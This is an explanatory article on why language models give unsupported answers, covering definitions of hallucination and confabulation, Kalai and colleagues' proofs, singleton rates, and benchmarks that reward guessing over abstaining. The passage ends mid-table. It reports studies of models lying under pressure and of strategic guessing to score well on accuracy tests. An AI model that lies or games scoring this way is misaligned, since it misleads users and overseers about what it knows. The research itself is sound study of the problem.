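# Why language models answer without sufficient information, and how far training for truthfulness can correct it

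## What counts as answering without sufficient information

A large language model is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about medicine, law, history and other people. The model usually gives a definite answer, even when neither its training nor the question provides grounds for one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and telling it to respond only if it knew. His birthday is in the autumn, but in three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

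*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) recounts that lawyers had to pay $5,000 for a mistake like this, after they submitted legal research containing invented cases that they believed to be real. Developers have tried to train the tendency out of their models. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) judged that encouraging truthfulness through supervision or reinforcement had been "only partially successful", citing a 2023 lecture by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. How far that judgment holds depends on what counts as a failure, and researchers use the same few words for rather different things.

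### How a model is made

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training algorithm automatically adjusts these weights whenever the model makes a mistake, and that whatever the model has learned about the world is stored somewhere in them.

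In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a very large collection of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one, often three or four characters), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more likely. The resulting base model continues a passage the way such passages tend to continue. Kalai and colleagues describe it as an approximation of the distribution of its training text.

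Pretraining teaches a language model to continue passages, and developers then train it further to make it a helpful assistant. All training after pretraining is called post-training. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, these are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate model trained on human judgements to predict which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result can replace the reward model. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence as imitation, then human feedback, then rewards that a program can verify.

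Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. For the Olmo 3 models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 45 billion tokens of post-training text, which is less than one per cent as much. This two-part division is a simplification, because the developers' account, *Olmo 3* (2025), also lists midtraining and long-context extension as stages. Token counts understate the effect of post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use.

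When a trained model answers a question, the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model has computed. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. The same model can therefore give different answers to an identically worded question when only the random seed, the number that starts off the draws, has changed.

### Where the information can be missing

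An unsupported answer is a definite answer for which the model has no adequate grounds in its training or in the prompt (the text the user supplies), even if the answer happens to be right. The simplest cases, such as Kalai's birthday, involve facts the model had little or no chance to learn because they never appeared in the training text, appeared only once in passing, or arose after training ended.

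Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that when a model gets an obscure fact wrong, it often has the fact stored. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model supplied the missing piece in more than half of its gradable attempts, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question put in its place. Then they asked about the same fact without the passage, in four ways, two of them reversed. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had 95 to 98 per cent of the facts stored, but without intermediate reasoning the frontier models could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them.

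Those figures come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text, so we can infer little from them about whether a model has stored a private person's birthday. But they complicate the idea of "absent or rare in training", because rarity seems to make a fact hard to recall more often than it keeps the model from storing it. In frontier models, storage of well-known and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall often differed by more than 25. This has little effect on the definition, because a model that answers "Blur" has no grounds for "Blur", even if "Oasis" is stored in its weights.

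The prompt can also lack the information needed to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned, and more training would not supply it. To produce many such cases, they deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A prompt can also contain a false premise. If someone asks what year Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Literature, a well-trained model has enough information to correct the premise, but no basis for naming any year.

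And sometimes nobody knows. No surviving source records what Socrates ate on the morning of his trial, and adding detail to the question would not help, which is how Kirichenko and colleagues separate unknown answers from underspecified ones. (They also include subjective questions, where the right answer depends on who is asking. Those fit less well here, since no missing fact would settle them.)

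The remedy depends on where the missing information can be found, if anywhere. A search engine might find the birthday, and asking the owner would settle the dose. For Socrates' breakfast, the only good response is abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Studies define abstention differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it refrains from answering directly, and they accept caveats and expressions of uncertainty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, uses "not attempted" only for responses that give no answer. A hedged wrong guess could therefore count as an abstention under the first definition and as an error under the second.

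### Confabulation and its look-alikes

Answering without sufficient information is popularly called hallucination, but that term covers more. In its broad sense, a hallucination is any plausible but false or ungrounded statement that a language model produces. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative definition, output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes reserving the word for confident errors. A wrong date introduced with "I'm not sure, but" is therefore a hallucination under Kalai and colleagues' definition but not under Yona and colleagues'. A correct date that the model guessed is a hallucination only under the grounding definition.

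Farquhar and colleagues thought this breadth was unhelpful because it groups together errors with different causes. They defined a narrower class, confabulations, in which models "fluently make claims that are both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed. Their example is the cancer drug sotorasib. When asked for its target, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation of the same protein. A companion post from their Oxford group, OATML, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gives a practical test, which is that a confabulated answer changes when the same question is asked again with a new seed.

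A misconception passes that test. If the training text often repeats that people use only a tenth of their brains, a model may say so every time. Its answer is wrong but not arbitrary, and the model has some grounds for it, though bad ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied stable errors in general. They drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent when all 15 meant the same as the model's most likely answer. On two question sets and nine models of different sizes, errors that varied were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

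Tan and colleagues do not establish whether all these consistent errors are misconceptions. One of their figures suggests that many are not, because when one 14-billion-parameter model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a question, a larger model from another family consistently made the same mistake only 9.6 per cent of the time. Both models should have picked up a widely circulated falsehood. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only one pair of models, but it leaves open the possibility that a model makes the same groundless guess every time. Such a guess would be an unsupported answer but not a confabulation.

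A lie can look the same as an answer given without sufficient information. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that someone accept it as true. Farquhar and colleagues have in mind a model that lies because training rewarded it. The word "belief" is contested for machines, and Ren and colleagues use it only to mean the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. They ask the model several times and record "no belief" if its replies conflict. By their definition, a model that wavers between G12C and G12D has no belief to contradict, so neither answer is a lie.

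Systematic failures of reasoning are a separate case, because the model may have all the information it needs. For example, a model might always conclude that a price that rises by 20 per cent and then falls by 20 per cent is back where it started. It has the numbers but applies a bad rule to them. Real failures can be less consistent. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered either 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the word was in the prompt. Variation is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a model lacks information.

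The hardest case for the definitions is the lucky guess. Suppose the correct answer is G12C, the model produces it in six samples out of ten and G12D in the other four, and each user asks only once. Four users in ten receive a confabulation. The other six receive a correct answer from the same process. Because it is correct, it is not a confabulation, but it is still unsupported. The model has some grounds, since it has narrowed a vast number of possible targets to two variants of one protein, but it has no grounds for the last letter, which determines which tumours the drug is meant for. Whether grounds are adequate depends on how exact an answer the question calls for.

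Farquhar and colleagues' detector, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies over repeated samples. They score it by how well it predicts that an answer is wrong. If the model's main answer on sotorasib happens to be the correct one, G12C, a warning counts as a false alarm, although a careful pharmacist would have wanted it.

The usage of "confabulation" is not settled, either. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) describes it as answering without sufficient knowledge, which results in arbitrary or inconsistent answers. This defines the word by its cause and brings it close to "unsupported answer", whereas Farquhar and colleagues define it by the symptom, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. Their narrower definition has the advantage that an observer can check it without knowing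 what the training data contained.

### What the measures count

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Truthfulness is whether the model's assertions are true, so a model that declined every question would never state a falsehood but would have zero accuracy. Honesty is whether the model's statements match its own beliefs, so a model can honestly repeat a misconception. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). A confabulating model has no stable belief to contradict, so teaching it not to lie would not by itself stop it from guessing.

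Calibration is the match between a model's confidence, stated or implied, and the share of its answers that are right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 60 per cent confidence, 60 per cent of them are correct. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and attaches 60 per cent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The ability to separate the two through confidence is a different property, called discrimination.

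The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

A model with a respectable-sounding AUROC can still have to withhold many correct answers to avoid giving wrong ones. Yona and colleagues found that AUROC typically ranges from 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25 per cent and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5 per cent by withholding suspect answers, the model had to discard 52 per cent of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28 per cent.

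A "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without knowing what the wrong answers were divided by. If a model gets 50 questions right and 40 wrong on a 100-question test and declines the other 10, its wrong answers make up 40 per cent of all questions, 44 per cent of the answers it attempted, and 80 per cent of the responses that were not correct. Each figure is useful, but the last measures how often the model answered when it did not have the right answer, not how often it is wrong overall. A far better model, with 95 right, 4 wrong and 1 declined, would also score 80 per cent on that measure.

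Jackson and colleagues use the last of these denominators, the responses that were not correct, and include partly correct answers among them. On their 6,000 questions, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. It therefore answered about 49 per cent of the questions wrongly, not the four in five that a hasty reader might assume. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16 per cent and a hallucination rate of only 26 per cent, because it declined much more often. Yet when it did answer, it was slightly less likely to be right. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 58 per cent of Haiku's answers were wrong, against 56 per cent of GPT-5's. Yona and colleagues accordingly ask for both accuracy over all questions and accuracy over those attempted (50 and 56 per cent in the invented test).

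None of these figures measures the rate of unsupported answers, because marking answers against a key doesn't show whether the model had enough information to give them. In the invented test, some of the 50 right answers may be lucky guesses, and some of the 40 wrong ones may repeat misconceptions that were common in the training text.

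## Why learning from text leads models to guess

A language model would still make things up if every sentence in its training text were true. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala first proved a version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, for a model that produces statements unprompted. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The proof concerns base models, which have had no post-training. Both later papers also make a separate argument that tests reward guessing.

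### Generating is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and colleagues set gibberish aside and divide the plausible texts a model might produce into two sets, valid texts (V) and errors (E). For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with a falsehood in it, and "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume that the training text contains no errors, which favors the model because real text contains many.

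They then imagine a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half the test strings come from the same source as the training text and are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to label each one. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it already assigns every string a probability. The rule is to label a string valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. (A model that spread all its probability evenly over the errors would give each of them exactly that much.) The theorem links the two tasks:

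error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test strings it labels wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E|, the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, is usually tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and those strings' share of the training source.

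The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. It can label an error as valid. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model must have given it a probability above 1/|E| for it to clear the threshold, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The classifier can also label a valid string as an error, because the model gave the string too little probability. The missing probability must then have gone to other strings. If it went to strings above the threshold, the model overproduces those and δ grows. The valid strings below the threshold can hold at most |V|/|E| in total. The rest goes to errors, so the model will generate them.

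The inequality is nearly exact for a private birthday. Suppose a model knows what a date looks like but knows nothing about the person, and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The error rate must then be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent, and the actual rate, 364/365, is the same to two decimal places. By contrast, a good model can tell correct spelling from incorrect spelling, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will make spelling mistakes, and models rarely do.

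### Why pretraining makes models calibrated

A model can avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting training documents at random. But both kinds of model are bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining improves.

To see why this keeps δ small, suppose that the strings above the threshold make up 70 per cent of the training source but the model gives them only 60 per cent of its probability. Multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, and shrinking the rest to compensate, would make the training text more likely and so reduce the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the steepness of the loss under this adjustment equals δ, here 0.1. When training has settled at a minimum, the slope is zero and so is δ, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The reciting model, by contrast, has a δ of 0.2 if the texts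 it has seen account for 80 per cent of what the source produces and it gives them all of its probability.

Calibration in this sense compares how often the model writes something with how often it occurs in text, rather than comparing confidence with correctness. It is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every string the same probability would also pass. The direct evidence that language models meet it is weaker than the mathematical argument. Kalai and Vempala reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but they point out that the chart covers answers to a multiple-choice test, not generated text.

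A model that predicts text well can still write falsehoods, even in a harmless sentence. In Kalai and Vempala's example, a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as it should. If the same model writes freely about what a named person ate last Tuesday and why, nearly everything it produces will be false.

### Facts that appear only once

For birthdays, much depends on how often a model will be asked about a person it has never read about. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such quantities from a sample, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next bird has about a 20 per cent chance of being a new species, because any of the 100 sightings could have come last, and for 20 of them the species would have been new at that point. Averaged over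 many samples, the estimate is very close to the true figure, and the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* cites a proof that it exceeds that figure by at most 1 divided by the number of observations.

The equivalent for training data is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. (Kalai and Vempala call it the monofact rate.) To turn it into a bound, Kalai and colleagues assume that the facts are arbitrary. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list, and no answer gives a clue to any other. The proof then uses a neat trick. The model cannot depend on answers it never saw, so one may as well imagine that those answers are drawn after training has finished. Whatever labels the model gives on those questions, it will be wrong half the time on average, and doubling a half gives back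 the whole unseen share. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. If questions differ in how many wrong answers they have, the smallest number counts.

If 20 million of 100 million examples about birthdays each concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 0.20. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, which makes the third term 145.5/10,000, or 0.0146. With perfect calibration, δ is zero and the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 0.18. The theorem also gives an upper bound of about 0.201 on the error rate of a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen, and otherwise abstains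 as often as the text does or picks a date at random. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve in this setting is therefore about a fifth.

The third term allows for bad luck in sampling, and it outweighs the other terms when the collection is small. With 1,000 examples it is about 2.4, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. At a singleton rate of 0.20, the bound rises above zero only after roughly 330,000 examples. The constants are the same in the 2025 and *Nature* versions. The 35 comes from requiring 99 per cent certainty, which adds 6 ln 300, or about 34.2, and is rounded up in the supplement's proof.

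The number of singletons only indicates how many people the text leaves out altogether, and those are the people about whom a calibrated model must guess. The result doesn't imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong, and a model may have memorised all 20 million. Real models can do worse than the bound because, as Calderon and colleagues found, they often fail to recall obscure facts that they have stored.

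Kalai and colleagues illustrate the bound with a case where 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, but the formula divides by the number of training examples, not the number of distinct facts, and one famous birthday can appear in thousands of examples. Suppose that, out of 100 million examples, 20 million each give a birthday that appears only once, and the other 80 million all concern 5 million well-known people. Four-fifths of the distinct birthdays would be singletons, but the singleton rate would still be 0.20. The error rate is likewise an average weighted by how often each question comes up in the training text, so someone who asks only about obscure people should expect far more errors.

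Adding many honest examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for such examples and its bound still holds. A calibrated base model learns how often writers decline to answer, and writers decline when they themselves don't know. Obituary writers know the date of death, so a model continuing an obituary will supply a date whether or not it has any grounds for one.

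The argument depends heavily on the facts being arbitrary. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption, in Kalai and Vempala's version, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which would leave a model almost no chance of making a scientific discovery. They add a middle group of statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If each of these has an even chance of being true, a model that draws on the group can expect one discovery for each falsehood. They trained models on materials science and gene regulation data with different singleton rates, and the models trained on more singletons correctly predicted more results from after their knowledge cutoffs. A model in such a field is still guessing, but it will be right far more often than when it guesses a birthday.

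The bound also fails to explain some notorious errors. Countries' capitals appear often in the training text, so models seldom get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, on publishers' pages, CVs and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references have been among the most prominent hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store every book and article. The invented court cases that cost the lawyers $5,000 may have a similar explanation.

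### A test in small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained bigram models on film records with six entries (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year). These models choose each entry based only on the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 records and generated 10,000 more. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Miscalibration also rose, so false records could increase only half as fast as the singleton rate without breaking the bound.

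A bigram model is an awkward test case because it picks the year based only on the genre, so it would get years wrong even if its training data covered every film. Models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less, although Miao and Kearns report that the relationship between the three quantities stayed the same.

They also fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, language models much smaller and older than today's, on 10,000 invented biographies. Lower singleton rates again went with less hallucination. They then deliberately worsened calibration by repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times near the end of training. This made the smaller T5 model overconfident about those examples and cut its hallucination rate by roughly 40 per cent. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while that of a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly. The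 result fits the theory, because a larger δ reduces the lower bound on errors. But the same late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and repetition at the start of training reduced their hallucination rates by only 8 to 10 per cent. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so the 40 per cent figure may not carry over.

Kalai and colleagues cite this work as largely corroborating their account. The support isn't wholly independent, because the published article lists as reviewers A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala. Also, none of the experiments involved pretraining a large model, which is the case the theory is about.

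### Errors with other causes

Models can also make errors when the prompt contains the answer. DeepSeek-V3, Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and some answers from the last two were as high as 6 and 7. Kalai and colleagues call this a poor-model error. The software splits the word into tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model doesn't receive it as a sequence of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D.

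Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. A trigram model uses only the words "out of" to continue both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should come next. If the two sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

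Models also copy errors from their training text, which the theorem assumes is free of them. Lin, Hilton and Evans called these errors "imitative falsehoods" and built a test for them, *TruthfulQA* (2022), around common misconceptions. Larger models of the time scored lower because they had learned the misconceptions better. Post-training has since reduced errors of this kind, including conspiracy theories, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

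Unfamiliar prompts cause a different kind of error. The riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead is well known, but a straightforward version of the question may be rare in text, and some models get it wrong. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which no true list can complete. To continue honestly, a model would have to break off and admit ignorance, but writers rarely start a list and then retract it, so a base model is unlikely to do so.

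Kalai and colleagues argue that writing one word at a time does not statistically explain why models guess, because any probability distribution over whole texts can be broken down into probabilities for each next word without changing it. Real models are imperfect, however, and everything they write has to continue from the words already produced. One consequence is what Zhang and colleagues (2024) called snowballing, in which a model makes a false claim early and then produces fluent text to support it, although it could recognise the claim as false if shown it separately.

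In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that the rate of unsupported claims rises proportionally more over the course of an answer in larger models. He had models from three open families write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. On one set of open-ended questions, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion weights) made unsupported claims 63 per cent of the time at the start of an answer, compared with 11 per cent for the largest (32 billion). By the end of the answer, the rate had risen by 14 per cent of its starting value in the small model and by 153 per cent in the large one.

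Those are relative increases, and the title overstates what they show. They imply final error rates of roughly 72 per cent for the small model and 28 per cent for the large one, so the large model was more reliable at both the start and the end. Over whole answers, 75 per cent of its claims were supported, against 37 per cent for the small model. Its error rate did rise more in absolute terms, by about 17 percentage points against 9, so these figures do show a decay in reliability.

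It is harder to establish whether one error causes the next. In the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported, compared with 1.08 times in the smallest model. But an answer can move into an obscure part of its subject, where several claims in a row would be unsupported anyway. To try to rule this out, Chakrabarti intervened after the first unsupported claim. At points where the model diverged sharply from a stronger one, he lowered the probability of the words on which their disagreement was unusual, while holding the average disagreement fixed. With the best setting for each of six models, later unsupported claims fell by 35 to 74 per cent. This is better evidence than the correlation, but the stronger model influences which words are chosen, so part of the improvement may come from its knowledge. The study is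 a single-author preprint, and Chakrabarti says a human spot check of the automatic fact-checking has still to be done.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Hallucination is inevitable in a trivial sense, because most language models give every string some probability above zero, so any falsehood could turn up eventually. Kalai and Vempala set this aside because only the rate matters in practice. Despite their paper's title, they also warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

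Xu and colleagues (2024) use computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out, to argue that language models will inevitably hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a program that connects a calculator to a database of questions and answers. It answers questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Limits on computation do restrict which questions a program can answer correctly. For example, no practical program can decrypt a well-encrypted message on demand, but it can always decline to answer.

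A second line of work concerns what a learner can do when it sees only valid examples and is never told what is invalid. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, recount a classic 1967 result that such a learner cannot, in general, identify the language behind the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) found that it can nevertheless reach a point after which every new string it generates is valid. Kalai and colleagues summarise this paper and a later one by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) as showing a trade-off between consistency (avoiding invalid output) and breadth (covering the full range of valid output), which the calculator with a database gives up. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must give up one or the other.

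Das and Srivastava ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They call the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data "innovation". They prove that if true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, any innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated, and more training data alone will not remove it. These are strong conditions. Their framework counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text could have produced it, so a true sentence from anywhere else is a hallucination. The model also can't infer which unseen statements are true, because the proof assumes that nothing it has read makes one likelier than another. And a model that abstains in words it has already seen doesn't innovate, so the result doesn't rule out avoiding hallucination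 by abstaining.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which properties a model must keep. A base model that matches the full range of an incomplete text must sometimes write falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues themselves call hallucinations inevitable "only for base models". But a model can avoid them while giving up very little. If the text in the 100 million birthday examples always gives a date, a model that answered for everyone it had read about and declined for everyone else would lose only its lucky guesses, one for every 365 people it declined to guess about. Its δ would be about 0.2, enough to cancel the bound. It would predict text slightly less well but be much more reliable about birthdays. To behave this way, it would have to distinguish the people it had read about from those it had not.

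## Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Developers want post-training to produce a model that declines to answer when it lacks the information. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing instead. Most of these tests report accuracy, so a right answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of getting a point, while a model that declines is certain to get zero.

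Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under binary grading, which gives every response either 0 or 1 and always gives abstentions 0. Suppose the grading scheme is known but the right answer is not, and the model assigns a probability to each plausible answer. There are finitely many plausible answers and at least one is right, so at least one must have a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, however weak the model's grounds are, while abstaining always scores zero. Web search doesn't change this, because a wrong guess still scores no lower than abstaining when the search turns up nothing.

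Suppose two models have learned the same facts, but when the answer is uncertain, one declines to respond and the other guesses. Over thousands of questions, some guesses will be right by chance, so the model that guesses will rank higher on accuracy. A developer who uses accuracy to choose between versions of a model will therefore choose the one that guesses.

### Which tests give credit for abstaining

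Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) in June 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Eight of the ten came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which each combine several tests into one ranking. The other two were SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

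The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Even here, "I don't know" may therefore score lower than an invented answer.

Nine out of ten slightly overstates the problem, because some of these tests have little to do with knowledge. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary of more than 300 words without using a comma, so the model has no missing fact to admit to. The argument applies most directly to tests of expert knowledge, such as GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. It also applies to SWE-bench, since a programmer may well prefer no repair to a bad one. The review covers only prominent rankings,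 however. HELM contains hundreds of tests, and some outside its main ranking do count "I don't know" as correct. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb, and "I don't know" is correct because the description doesn't say who did it.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports each model's calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly, with a stated confidence of 0 per cent, would have a calibration error of zero.

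Tests graded by language models can also reward a bluff that is wrong, because the graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

### Two models on the same questions

In OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues summarise the argument and compare two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with one right answer each. The figures come from the GPT-5 system card, in which OpenAI reported its tests of that family of models. The first three rows of the table are shares of all questions, and the last two are calculated from them.

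| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of responses that were not right | 33% | 99% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers, which an accuracy ranking doesn't show.

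The announcement attributes this to strategic guessing. That is plausible, but the models differ in other ways, and the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from what each one knows and how much from how readily it answers. If they knew roughly the same facts, o4-mini's 51 extra attempts per 100 questions produced 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. Its extra guesses were then right about 4 per cent of the time, which is still enough to raise its score under binary grading.

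### Making errors cost points

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Exams for people have long done this, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The more confident a model should be before it answers, the larger the deduction should be.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses *k* and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To put the break-even point at a chosen confidence *t*, set *t* equal to *k*/(1 + *k*) and solve for *k*:

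penalty = *t*/(1 − *t*)

Suppose a model is 60 per cent confident in an answer, and that this confidence is accurate. Under plain accuracy, *t* and the penalty are both 0, so the expected score for answering is 0.6. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 and the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should still answer. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 and the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

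The 2025 preprint lists the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model breaks even at two-thirds confidence. A model that was 70 per cent confident would therefore gain 0.1 points on average by answering, even though the instructions were to answer only above 75 per cent confidence.

With a penalty of 1 point per error, the SimpleQA ranking reverses. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26, or −4, and o4-mini would score 24 − 75, or −51. Any penalty above about 0.04 points would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. But with a penalty of 1, both models score worse than a program that declined every question, which would get zero. gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, still answered too many questions for that penalty, even though it abstained on more than half.

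### Telling the model what an error costs

The best policy depends on the size of the penalty, so a model can't reliably choose it when the penalty isn't stated. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 95 per cent chance of answering correctly on 40 of them, a 60 per cent chance on 30, and a 10 per cent chance on the other 30. The table shows the expected total score for three policies.

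| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 59 | 41 | 59 | 18 | −64 |
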